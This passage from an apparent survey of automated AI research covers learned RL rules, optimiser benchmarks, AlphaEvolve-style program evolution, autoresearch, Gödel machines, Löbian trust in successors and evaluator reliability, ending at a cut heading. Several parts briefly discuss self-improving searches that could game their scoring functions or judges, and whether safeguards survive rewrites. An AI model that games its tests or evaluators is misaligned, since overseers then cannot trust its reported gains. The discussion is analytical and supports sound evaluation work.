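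*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) goes further and describes DiscoRL, a method that learns a whole rule for reinforcement learning. Hand-designed rules usually specify what an agent predicts, such as its future reward. A DiscoRL agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and sets targets for both its behaviour and its predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring both closer to those targets. An outer optimisation adjusts the meta-network to increase the reward that a population of agents receives. The learned rule is a network and can't be read as a formula, but the researchers found that some of the predictions anticipated large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be.

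The version called Disco57, which learned its rule on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on them, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. It outperformed earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few extreme games cannot dominate it. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it, and this is better evidence that it is general. Disco103, discovered on a more varied set of environments, was stronger still. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues reported "non-trivial performance" on Atari from an earlier rule learned only in toy environments, so more and harder environments seem to have helped a great deal. All these results come from games, so they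 don't show how well such a rule would train a language model.

### Fair comparisons and the case of Muon

New optimisers are often said to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, meaning that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much data to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of the larger claims came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser with no real advantage could appear to double the speed of training.

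*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared eleven optimisers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It tuned each one separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change improved the result. Shared settings would have been unfair, since Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. The paper also compared only finished runs, because rankings can flip late in training as the learning rate falls. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

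Wen and colleagues found that Lion was up to 5% slower than AdamW, and that its disadvantage grew with model size. In the Lion paper, Chen and colleagues had found the opposite trend on language. Unequal tuning may explain the difference, although Chen and colleagues say they tuned every optimiser well. Batch size may also matter, since they found that Lion gains more from large batches. Wen and colleagues tested only language models, so their findings don't contradict Lion's results on images.

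The fastest optimisers in the comparison treat each matrix of weights as a whole. The best known is Muon, which people designed: Keller Jordan and collaborators published it in 2024. Muon splits the momentum matrix into directions and strengths, $M = P\Sigma Q^\top$, and discards the strengths:

$$u_t = P Q^\top$$

Muon is designed to turn a momentum matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere into one with 1 and 1 on its diagonal, so the weak direction moves as far as the strong one. Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Lion does something similar to individual numbers.

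Muon's speed-up also shrank with model size, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. Developers have still used Muon to train large models, including GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) reached a lower loss with Muon than in its original AdamW run. The Muon runs used batches two and three times as large, at sizes where AdamW became unstable. Training stably with larger batches is a practical advantage on big clusters, but these runs don't show how the two optimisers compare when each has its best settings.

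The shrinking speed-up also has a likely explanation. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that weight decay mostly acts as an indirect control on how fast a matrix changes direction. They replaced it with a direct control that fixes the length of each step and then rescales the matrix to its original size. With this change, Muon kept a speed-up of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, it finished with a lower loss than AdamW, though the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand.

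Counting tokens also ignores the time Muon's extra arithmetic takes. In small experiments on text and images, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the two were ranked by training time. In the version of Muon used there, the optimiser took up over half the training time. A good implementation can keep the overhead below 10%, according to Wen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, so much of this extra time comes from the code. Muon was also more sensitive to careless tuning. With one setting drawn at random, it fell an average of 13.66% short of the best available result, against 7.52% for AdamW.

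### Optimisers written by language-model agents

Of the optimisers that agents wrote in 2026, RS-MR has had the largest test. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced it, which has four agents: one proposes hypotheses, one turns them into candidate optimisers, one compiles and tests the candidates, and one reviews the results. The candidates are written in a restricted programming language, so a compiler can reject invalid ones before they use any training time.

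RS-MR modifies Muon. It evens out the rows of the momentum matrix before Muon's main step, then damps updates that are too large. It also divides the matrix into blocks and multiplies each block's update by two numbers between 0 and 1. One is high when the momentum has agreed with recent gradients, the other when the proposed update agrees with the current gradient. A block with no agreement either way takes about a quarter of the normal step.

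Li and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with each optimiser for 3,000 steps. RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better), compared with 0.8029 for Muon and 0.8984 for AdamW. It was ahead of Muon at every checkpoint and needed only 0.4% more optimiser memory.

The lead over Muon is about half a percent, and there are several reasons for caution. All the optimisers had the same batch size and number of steps, which may not have suited them equally. The lead over AdamW is about 22 times as large, which suggests that the shared set-up suited Muon-like methods. The runs were also short, with less than a third as much data relative to model size as the shortest runs in Wen and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues also chose RS-MR for its performance in long training runs of this kind, so the result may not be a held-out score.

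Claude Fable 5 wrote a training recipe that was tested more carefully, but on a much smaller model. The nanoGPT optimiser speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 attempts by 18 AI models, all without internet access. Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in 8.7 days. Each record had to hold up on average over eight training runs with fixed random seeds, by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The best human claim at the time was 2,600 steps.

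None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), gave agents access to ideas that people had posted publicly. After about 10,000 training runs, the agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930, mostly by combining and tuning those ideas. When the rules required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method, the models also fell well short of a human method.

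A smaller case study, *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), reports changes to Muon that improved on the original by about 5% at 124 million parameters, but notes that only a search of earlier work would show whether any of them are new.

Agents can improve training without inventing a new optimiser. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) reports that an agent improved the results of a live recommender system by replacing one old optimiser, Adagrad, with another, RMSprop. The agent also adjusted the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the optimiser's settings, which cut training time by a factor of eight. No newly invented update rule in the fair comparisons comes close to that speed-up, although the recommender had probably been poorly tuned beforehand.

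### What a better optimiser feeds back

A better optimiser mainly reduces the cost of the next training run. Wen and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison that pre-training accounted for over 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, so the saving applies to most of the total. An optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast saves about 9% of the training tokens, and one that is 1.3 times as fast saves about 23%. Later runs get the same saving, but increasing it requires another discovery.

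Finding Lion did not make it easier to find the next optimiser. The search still had the same 45 functions, random changes and small tests. It could start from Lion instead of AdamW, but a swap test, which gives the old and new searches the same starting point, would show no difference between them. Lion would not reduce the compute needed for each trial by much either, because each trial trains a model with the new candidate. A better optimiser saves more compute in searches for something else, such as an architecture or data mix, where every trial can use it.

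Feedback becomes possible when a language model searches for better optimisers, because an optimiser also trained that model. DeepSeek used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, and in Prime Intellect's August experiment DeepSeek V4 Pro cut a Muon baseline from 3,290 training steps to 3,205. The feedback would strengthen only if training with less compute led to models that were noticeably better at research. Prime Intellect found that almost all the models had the same winning ideas, and that the best ones did better because they repeated borderline experiments, dropped changes that no longer helped and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. A faster optimiser doesn't itself give a model these research habits, but it could help if the developer uses the saved compute to train a model that has them.

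## Evolving programs with language models

The search that produced Lion is an example of genetic programming, which computer scientists have used for decades. That search made random changes to single programs (mutation), but genetic programming can also combine parts of two programs (crossover). Its weak point is how it varies programs. People have to write the rules for changing a program in advance, and random changes take no account of what the program is for, so most of them break it or achieve nothing.

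Language models are trained on a lot of code, so they can propose changes that a programmer might try. Google DeepMind used this idea in FunSearch (2023), which found new and provably correct results on an open mathematical problem. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's limits. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. A search took millions of samples from small models, and larger models didn't help.

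### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Thousands of samples are enough. A person supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which has to run but can be crude. Comments in the code mark the blocks the system may change. The scoring function runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the goal is to find large graphs with some property, for example, the function runs the candidate to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property and returns its size.

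The rest is a loop:

```
archive = [starting program and its scores]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from archive
    prompt = instructions + examples + parent, with scores
    edits  = language_model(prompt)
    child  = parent with edits applied
    scores = evaluate(child)
    add child and scores to archive
return best program in archive
```

The prompt contains the parent, several earlier programs with their scores, and any background the user adds, such as equations or a research paper. The model outputs edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and its replacement. In one example from Novikov and colleagues' paper, the parent is an image classifier with three blocks of layers, and the proposed edits would add three more and replace the Adam optimiser with AdamW. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and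 the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones.

Scoring one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can make candidates pass cheaper tests first, much as Lion's developers did.

The archive has to let the search build on its best programs without filling up with near-copies of them. AlphaEvolve combines two older methods to do this. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each, so an unusual program only has to beat others of its type. Island models keep several populations mostly separate, so the descendants of one early success can't take over all of them.

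For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program started from the best construction so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Across more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49. The search program behind that result evolved through 15 successive mutations.

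### Results inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. A chip multiplies large matrices in smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule, scoring each version by its running time on real TPUs. The rule changes only how the chip divides the work, so a bad rule can slow the multiplication but can't make its result wrong.

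Google collected matrix shapes from actual use, gave half of them to the search and held out the rest to test whether the new rule worked more generally. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. The search took days, while the same work had previously taken engineers several months according to the paper, or weeks according to the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

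Another result concerns how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle can't accept more work, so the idle processors go to waste. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this priority score:

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

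The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job needs half of each resource scores −3. One where it needs 20% of the processors and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, although $c + m$ is the same. The rule therefore favours machines where a job uses up both resources evenly. It beat the existing rule in simulations on workloads that were not used in the search. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

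AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% for a model already in use. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, although other design tools independently found the same saving at a later stage.

### How much the savings compound

Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that the feedback takes months. A simple calculation shows how weak the resulting loop is. Suppose the first round of improvement takes time $T$ and saves 1% of training time, which makes the next round 1% shorter, and that this happens again every round. Ten rounds then take

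$$T\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^9) = T\,\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{0.01} \approx 9.56\,T$$

instead of $10\,T$. If a round takes six months, the feedback saves about two and a half months over five years. Even this is generous. It assumes that every round finds another 1% and that a round consists entirely of training. If people spend half of each round choosing problems, writing tests and reviewing results, ten rounds take about $9.78\,T$.

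The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. With a saving of 20% per round, the ten rounds would take about $4.5\,T$. The 0.7% of recovered capacity doesn't change the result much, because Google gains it once and shares it among all its computing work.

A better language model could have a larger effect than faster training. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues replaced its mixture of models with a single small one, so a stronger Gemini should make it better at finding improvements. They suggest training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results, and think this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too.

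Google now uses AlphaEvolve much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's May 2026 report, *AlphaEvolve*, the system has become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and the next generation includes one of its circuit designs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and its ideas for compilers made software take up nearly 9% less space. The report has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the 1% saving has grown.

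Other companies report larger gains on their own systems. At the payments company Klarna, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of a large training pipeline, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Meta has a similar system for kernels, and *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times in one case study.

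### Open systems and autoresearch

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but several open systems use the same method. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need few trials. It rejects candidates that resemble earlier ones and chooses among several language models during a run. In one published run, which cost about $12, it searched for the best way to pack 26 circles into a square. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a newer system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

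In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler loop. A coding agent edits a single file, which contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training code. The agent then trains the model for five minutes and measures the prediction error on separate validation data. It keeps the change if the error has fallen and undoes it otherwise. Every experiment starts from the current best version, rather than from a population of programs. The agent may not change the code that measures the error, and a person writes the agent's instructions.

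In one run of about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is an average of roughly half a percent per kept change. Garry's List describes another run in which the agent had kept 29 changes after 276 experiments.

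The changes were mostly small adjustments, such as new constants for AdamW and an extra multiplier in the attention mechanism. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) point out in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that some were only different random seeds. A new seed can lower the error by luck, and a loop that keeps every change that lowers the error will keep some of these. The speed-up on the larger model is better evidence of real improvement, because luck on the small model is unlikely to carry over. Karpathy called the adjustments real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

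Cunningham and Shetty expect loops like this to produce one-time jumps. They compare the possible improvements to apples on a tree, where the agent can reach only the lower ones. If $\lambda$ is the share within the agent's reach, the share left after human effort $x_H$ and agent effort $x_A$ is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and only agents work, the share left falls towards 70% and never goes below it, however long they run. A second run of the same agent therefore finds much less than the first. A stronger model raises $\lambda$ and allows another jump.

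This model is deliberately simple. It leaves out the fact, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, that human discoveries can create new, easy improvements for agents to find. A new architecture, for example, comes with new settings to tune. Agents would then keep finding improvements, but at a pace that depends on people.

### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

A system like AlphaEvolve could owe its results to the evolutionary search, or to a good language model making many attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The other generates programs in batches, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs, so it lacks the selection step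 that defines evolution.

All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic prompts, with a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method could generate 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. These results are more credible because Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern.

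ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing depended a good deal on how the task was worded. Its usual prompt includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and along the edges. It reached its published result in all three attempts with the hints, but in one of three without them. A comparison in which only one system gets such hints therefore partly measures their effect.

The problem's formulation mattered even more. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison matched that result. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. They note that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems,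 had also found that a good formulation can decide whether a search gets stuck.

Other results suggest that building on earlier programs helps. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the model the same starting program, and it did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. *JAXBench* (2026) found a larger difference on five TPU kernels, with 144 attempts per kernel for each method. Independent sampling produced no correct program for four of the five kernels. The average speed-up was 1.07 times for independent sampling, 2.43 times for revising earlier attempts, 3.82 times for revising them with extra context, and 3.79 times for Autocomp, a purpose-built optimisation system.

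These findings are fairly consistent. Independent sampling fails when correct programs are rare, because new attempts can't build on ones that nearly worked. Feedback from earlier attempts solves much of that problem, and Gideoni and colleagues' batch method provides some of this feedback. The evidence for elaborate ways of choosing parent programs is weaker. Novikov and colleagues compared evolution with a baseline that had no feedback, which doesn't isolate the effect of parent selection, and in *JAXBench* a simple loop with good context did about as well as Autocomp.

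Larger budgets could still favour evolution. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had far more computing time and expert help, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. They say their findings probably hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system, given hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems.

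Search records help explain why simple methods do so well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four open systems. The winning program was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. The most common type of edit changed a numerical setting, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

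Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's final result. On these problems, much of the later evolution was an inefficient way to tune numbers. But the search had already produced the programs they tuned, so the results don't show that evolution only tunes numbers.

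### The search procedure stays fixed

AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and autoresearch all improve programs ($X$ in the notation of the four-question test) from round to round, while the search procedure (the improver $I$) stays largely the same. AlphaEvolve is a partial exception because its models write some of the instructions in their own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate archive. EvoX, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, is another because it adapts its search strategy during a run. Agents that rewrite their own code change more of $I$ than either of these systems.

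One reason to keep the search procedure fixed is that testing a new version of it takes a whole search, while testing a candidate program takes only one run. In Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, a ShinkaEvolve search cost $20 and took about ten hours. Trying 100 versions of the procedure on nine problems would cost $18,000 and take 9,000 hours of running time, even with only one search per version on each problem, which is too few to average out luck. Testing 900 candidate programs would cost about $20 to $40.

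The scoring function stays fixed because a search that could change it might just make the test easier. People therefore write it, and writing it well can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The method can't be used on problems without an automatic score, which include most laboratory science.

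These limits rule out some of the most valuable improvements. AlphaEvolve lowered the uncertainty bound by 0.0002, but the larger gain came from a different formulation of the problem, which AlphaEvolve had no way to choose. A fixed search also cannot correct its own inefficiencies. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and that this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. They suggest showing the model the deleted lines or filtering out the repeats. The systems made neither change in thousands of rounds, so a person will have to do it.

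## What justifies keeping a change: proof, test or judgement

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch use a fixed score to decide which changes to keep, but an agent that rewrites its own code needs a stronger justification, because each rewrite it accepts can affect how it produces and judges the next one. The strictest standard available is mathematical proof.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

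The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A utility function defines success. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time $t$ to the end of its life $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The machine also contains axioms, statements that it takes as true without proof. They describe how its hardware moves from one state to the next, what its own initial code is, what its computing steps cost and what its designers know about the environment. Probability theory covers what they don't know. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own source code.

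The last part is the proof searcher. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. Each line of the proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule of inference, so checking a proof is trivial. The proof has to end in what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time themselves.

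The theorem is strong mainly because the value of not switching, on its right-hand side, includes any better rewrite the machine would find later if it kept searching. Proving the theorem therefore shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The proof also accounts for later rewrites, since their effects are part of the utility. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

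"Globally optimal" here means only that switching to the new program beats continuing the search, given the utility function, the axioms and the searcher the machine began with. The new program need not be the best possible one. The result also assumes that the axioms don't contradict each other. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, the machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, not calculate either value. Schmidhuber imagines an agent at 8 pm with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the perfect route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry.

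### Why nobody has built one

One obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and each program's share of the running time shrinks exponentially with its length. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in $10^{34}$ of the running time. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second could need 300 million years to give that program a single step. The machine can speed up its own searcher, but it has to find a proof first.

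The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a language model could suggest the proofs instead. Deciding what to prove would still be the harder problem. Whether new weights will be better depends on the data the model will receive, and nobody has axioms that describe, say, all the requests users will make next year. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify this as the practical difficulty in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They point out that formal reasoning can handle chance, but it needs a suitable model of the environment and a proof about a complicated learning system.

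By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and has axioms a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore pass up real improvements whose benefit it can't prove from its axioms. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

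Schmidhuber replies that such results concern infinite classes of programs, while a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of cases. Specialists regularly prove facts about particular programs and chip designs, which supports his reply. He is less convincing when he adds that people can't do much without a proof either, because people often adopt unproved improvements. For example, developers train large models with Muon because of how it performed in experiments, and they wouldn't be using it if they had waited for a proof.

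### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new program will also act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes it. Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving it safe, and could build agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't predict each of B's actions, particularly if B is more capable, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves safe really is safe. Because B uses the same axioms, A would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

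Löb's theorem rules this out. Let $T$ be the agents' formal system, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$. Then:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

For example, $\varphi$ could be the false statement $0 = 1$. If $T$ could prove "if $T$ proves that $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$", it could also prove that $0 = 1$ and would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove, in general, that the statements it proves are true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a system can prove this about a particular statement only when it can already prove the statement itself.

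A could instead give B a weaker set of axioms, which A can prove to be sound. B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker set. After enough generations, the agents could prove very little.

Several replies try to avoid this decline. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a separate notion, weaker than truth, of what an agent is entitled to assert. It notes that a solution for a self-modifying machine could amount to placing some of the source code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the idea of belief. Its agents need strong evidence for what they believe and never believe contradictions, but they don't always know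 whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in that logic.

Another reply is to give up certainty, since Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) used this in *Understanding Trust* to sketch some first results about agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. One result is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. But this agent fixes its whole plan in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself whose decisions it can't predict.

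The second result covers an agent that decides one situation at a time, and it needs the extra assumption that the agent's decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. Both results concern agents that have no wish to change, so they are useful for preserving a safeguard but not for identifying a change worth making.

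The Löb difficulty hardly matters for current self-improving systems, because their designers don't require proof that a successor is trustworthy. It would matter to someone who wanted a guarantee that an AI system's safeguards would survive every future rewrite. Nobody has such a guarantee, and tests can't provide one because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

### Evaluators from strong to weak

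Without a proof that a whole rewrite is beneficial, a system has to rely on weaker evidence. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the available evaluators from most to least reliable: formal checkers, feedback from running the code, learned judges and the model's own confidence. It helps to split the second level into hidden tests and familiar benchmarks, because a test that the system can't see is harder to exploit.

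| Ground for keeping a change | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | The change meets a written specification | The specification can omit something important |
| Hidden tests | The change works on cases the system couldn't see | The cases may be few, or may leak |
| Benchmark score | The change works on known tasks | The system can adapt to those tasks |
| Learned judge | Another model prefers the result | The judge has biases that a search can exploit |
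| The model's own opinion | The model is confident | Confident mistakes pass |

A formal checker proves much less than a Gödel machine would have to. It can establish that a new sorting program always sorts correctly, but not whether the agent will be better off with it. The check is sound, though, so a search can repeat it millions of times without accepting a false proof.

Chen and colleagues found that the systems with the most convincing self-improvement tend to have the most reliable evaluators. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, rely on the top two levels. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". Part of the pattern may instead arise because formal checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, where language models are already strong and progress is easy to demonstrate. A loop that improves a model's essays might work well without anyone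 being able to show it.

The stronger forms of justification also cover fewer tasks. Few tasks have the formal specification that a proof needs, while a model can give an opinion on anything, which is why developers use learned judges despite their faults. The survey cites early measurements in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own work. It also cites a study in which twelve leading models assessed the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic.

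A judge can fail without any sign of trouble. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that collects records of agents' work as training data and uses a language model to score the diversity of each set. Sets that score too low aren't used for training. The researchers tested this gate on sets with different degrees of imbalance, in 172 settings with ten runs each. Given identical inputs, two larger models lowered their scores as the imbalance grew, while the judge in use gave much the same score throughout. The gate therefore did almost nothing to screen out unbalanced sets, and a handful of test calls would have shown this.

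The weakest basis for keeping a change is a model's criticism of its own work with no outside information. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies did this for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round raised the amount of new information again. New information doesn't necessarily make an answer better, so these results show that the loops stalled, but not how much quality they lost.

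### Why the best score is too high

Even an unbiased test gives misleading results when a search uses it many times and picks the candidate with the best score. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current version, and tests each one once. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score will be about 0.05 too high on average, which looks like a gain of five percentage points on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

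Even a fairly large test can give noisy scores. If a candidate has an even chance of solving each task, its score has a standard deviation of 0.02 on 625 tasks and 0.05 on 100 tasks. On the 100-task test, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates appears about 0.125 better than it is.

The problem remains when some candidates really are better. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise is still 0.02. The winner of 100 will score about 0.056 above average, but its true quality will be only about 0.011 above average. Picking the top score still helps, but about four-fifths of the apparent gain is luck.

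An inflated score can also block later progress. If the search stores the lucky winner's score as the one to beat, a new candidate that is truly 0.02 better needs another 0.03 of luck to pass. With the same noise, such a candidate passes about one time in fifteen. The search may then seem to have run out of improvements when it is rejecting most of them.

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. Averaging 25 runs per candidate reduces the standard deviation to 0.004 and the winner's expected excess to 0.01, but it takes 25 times as much compute. Testing every candidate once and repeating the test only for the best few takes less.

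A held-out score removes the excess more directly. The search picks its winner using one set of tasks, and the developers then score only that winner on new ones. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is right on average. This works only if the held-out scores aren't used for selection. If a hundred successive winners are compared on the same held-out tasks and the best is kept, its score will tend to be too high again.

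### Statistical acceptance rules

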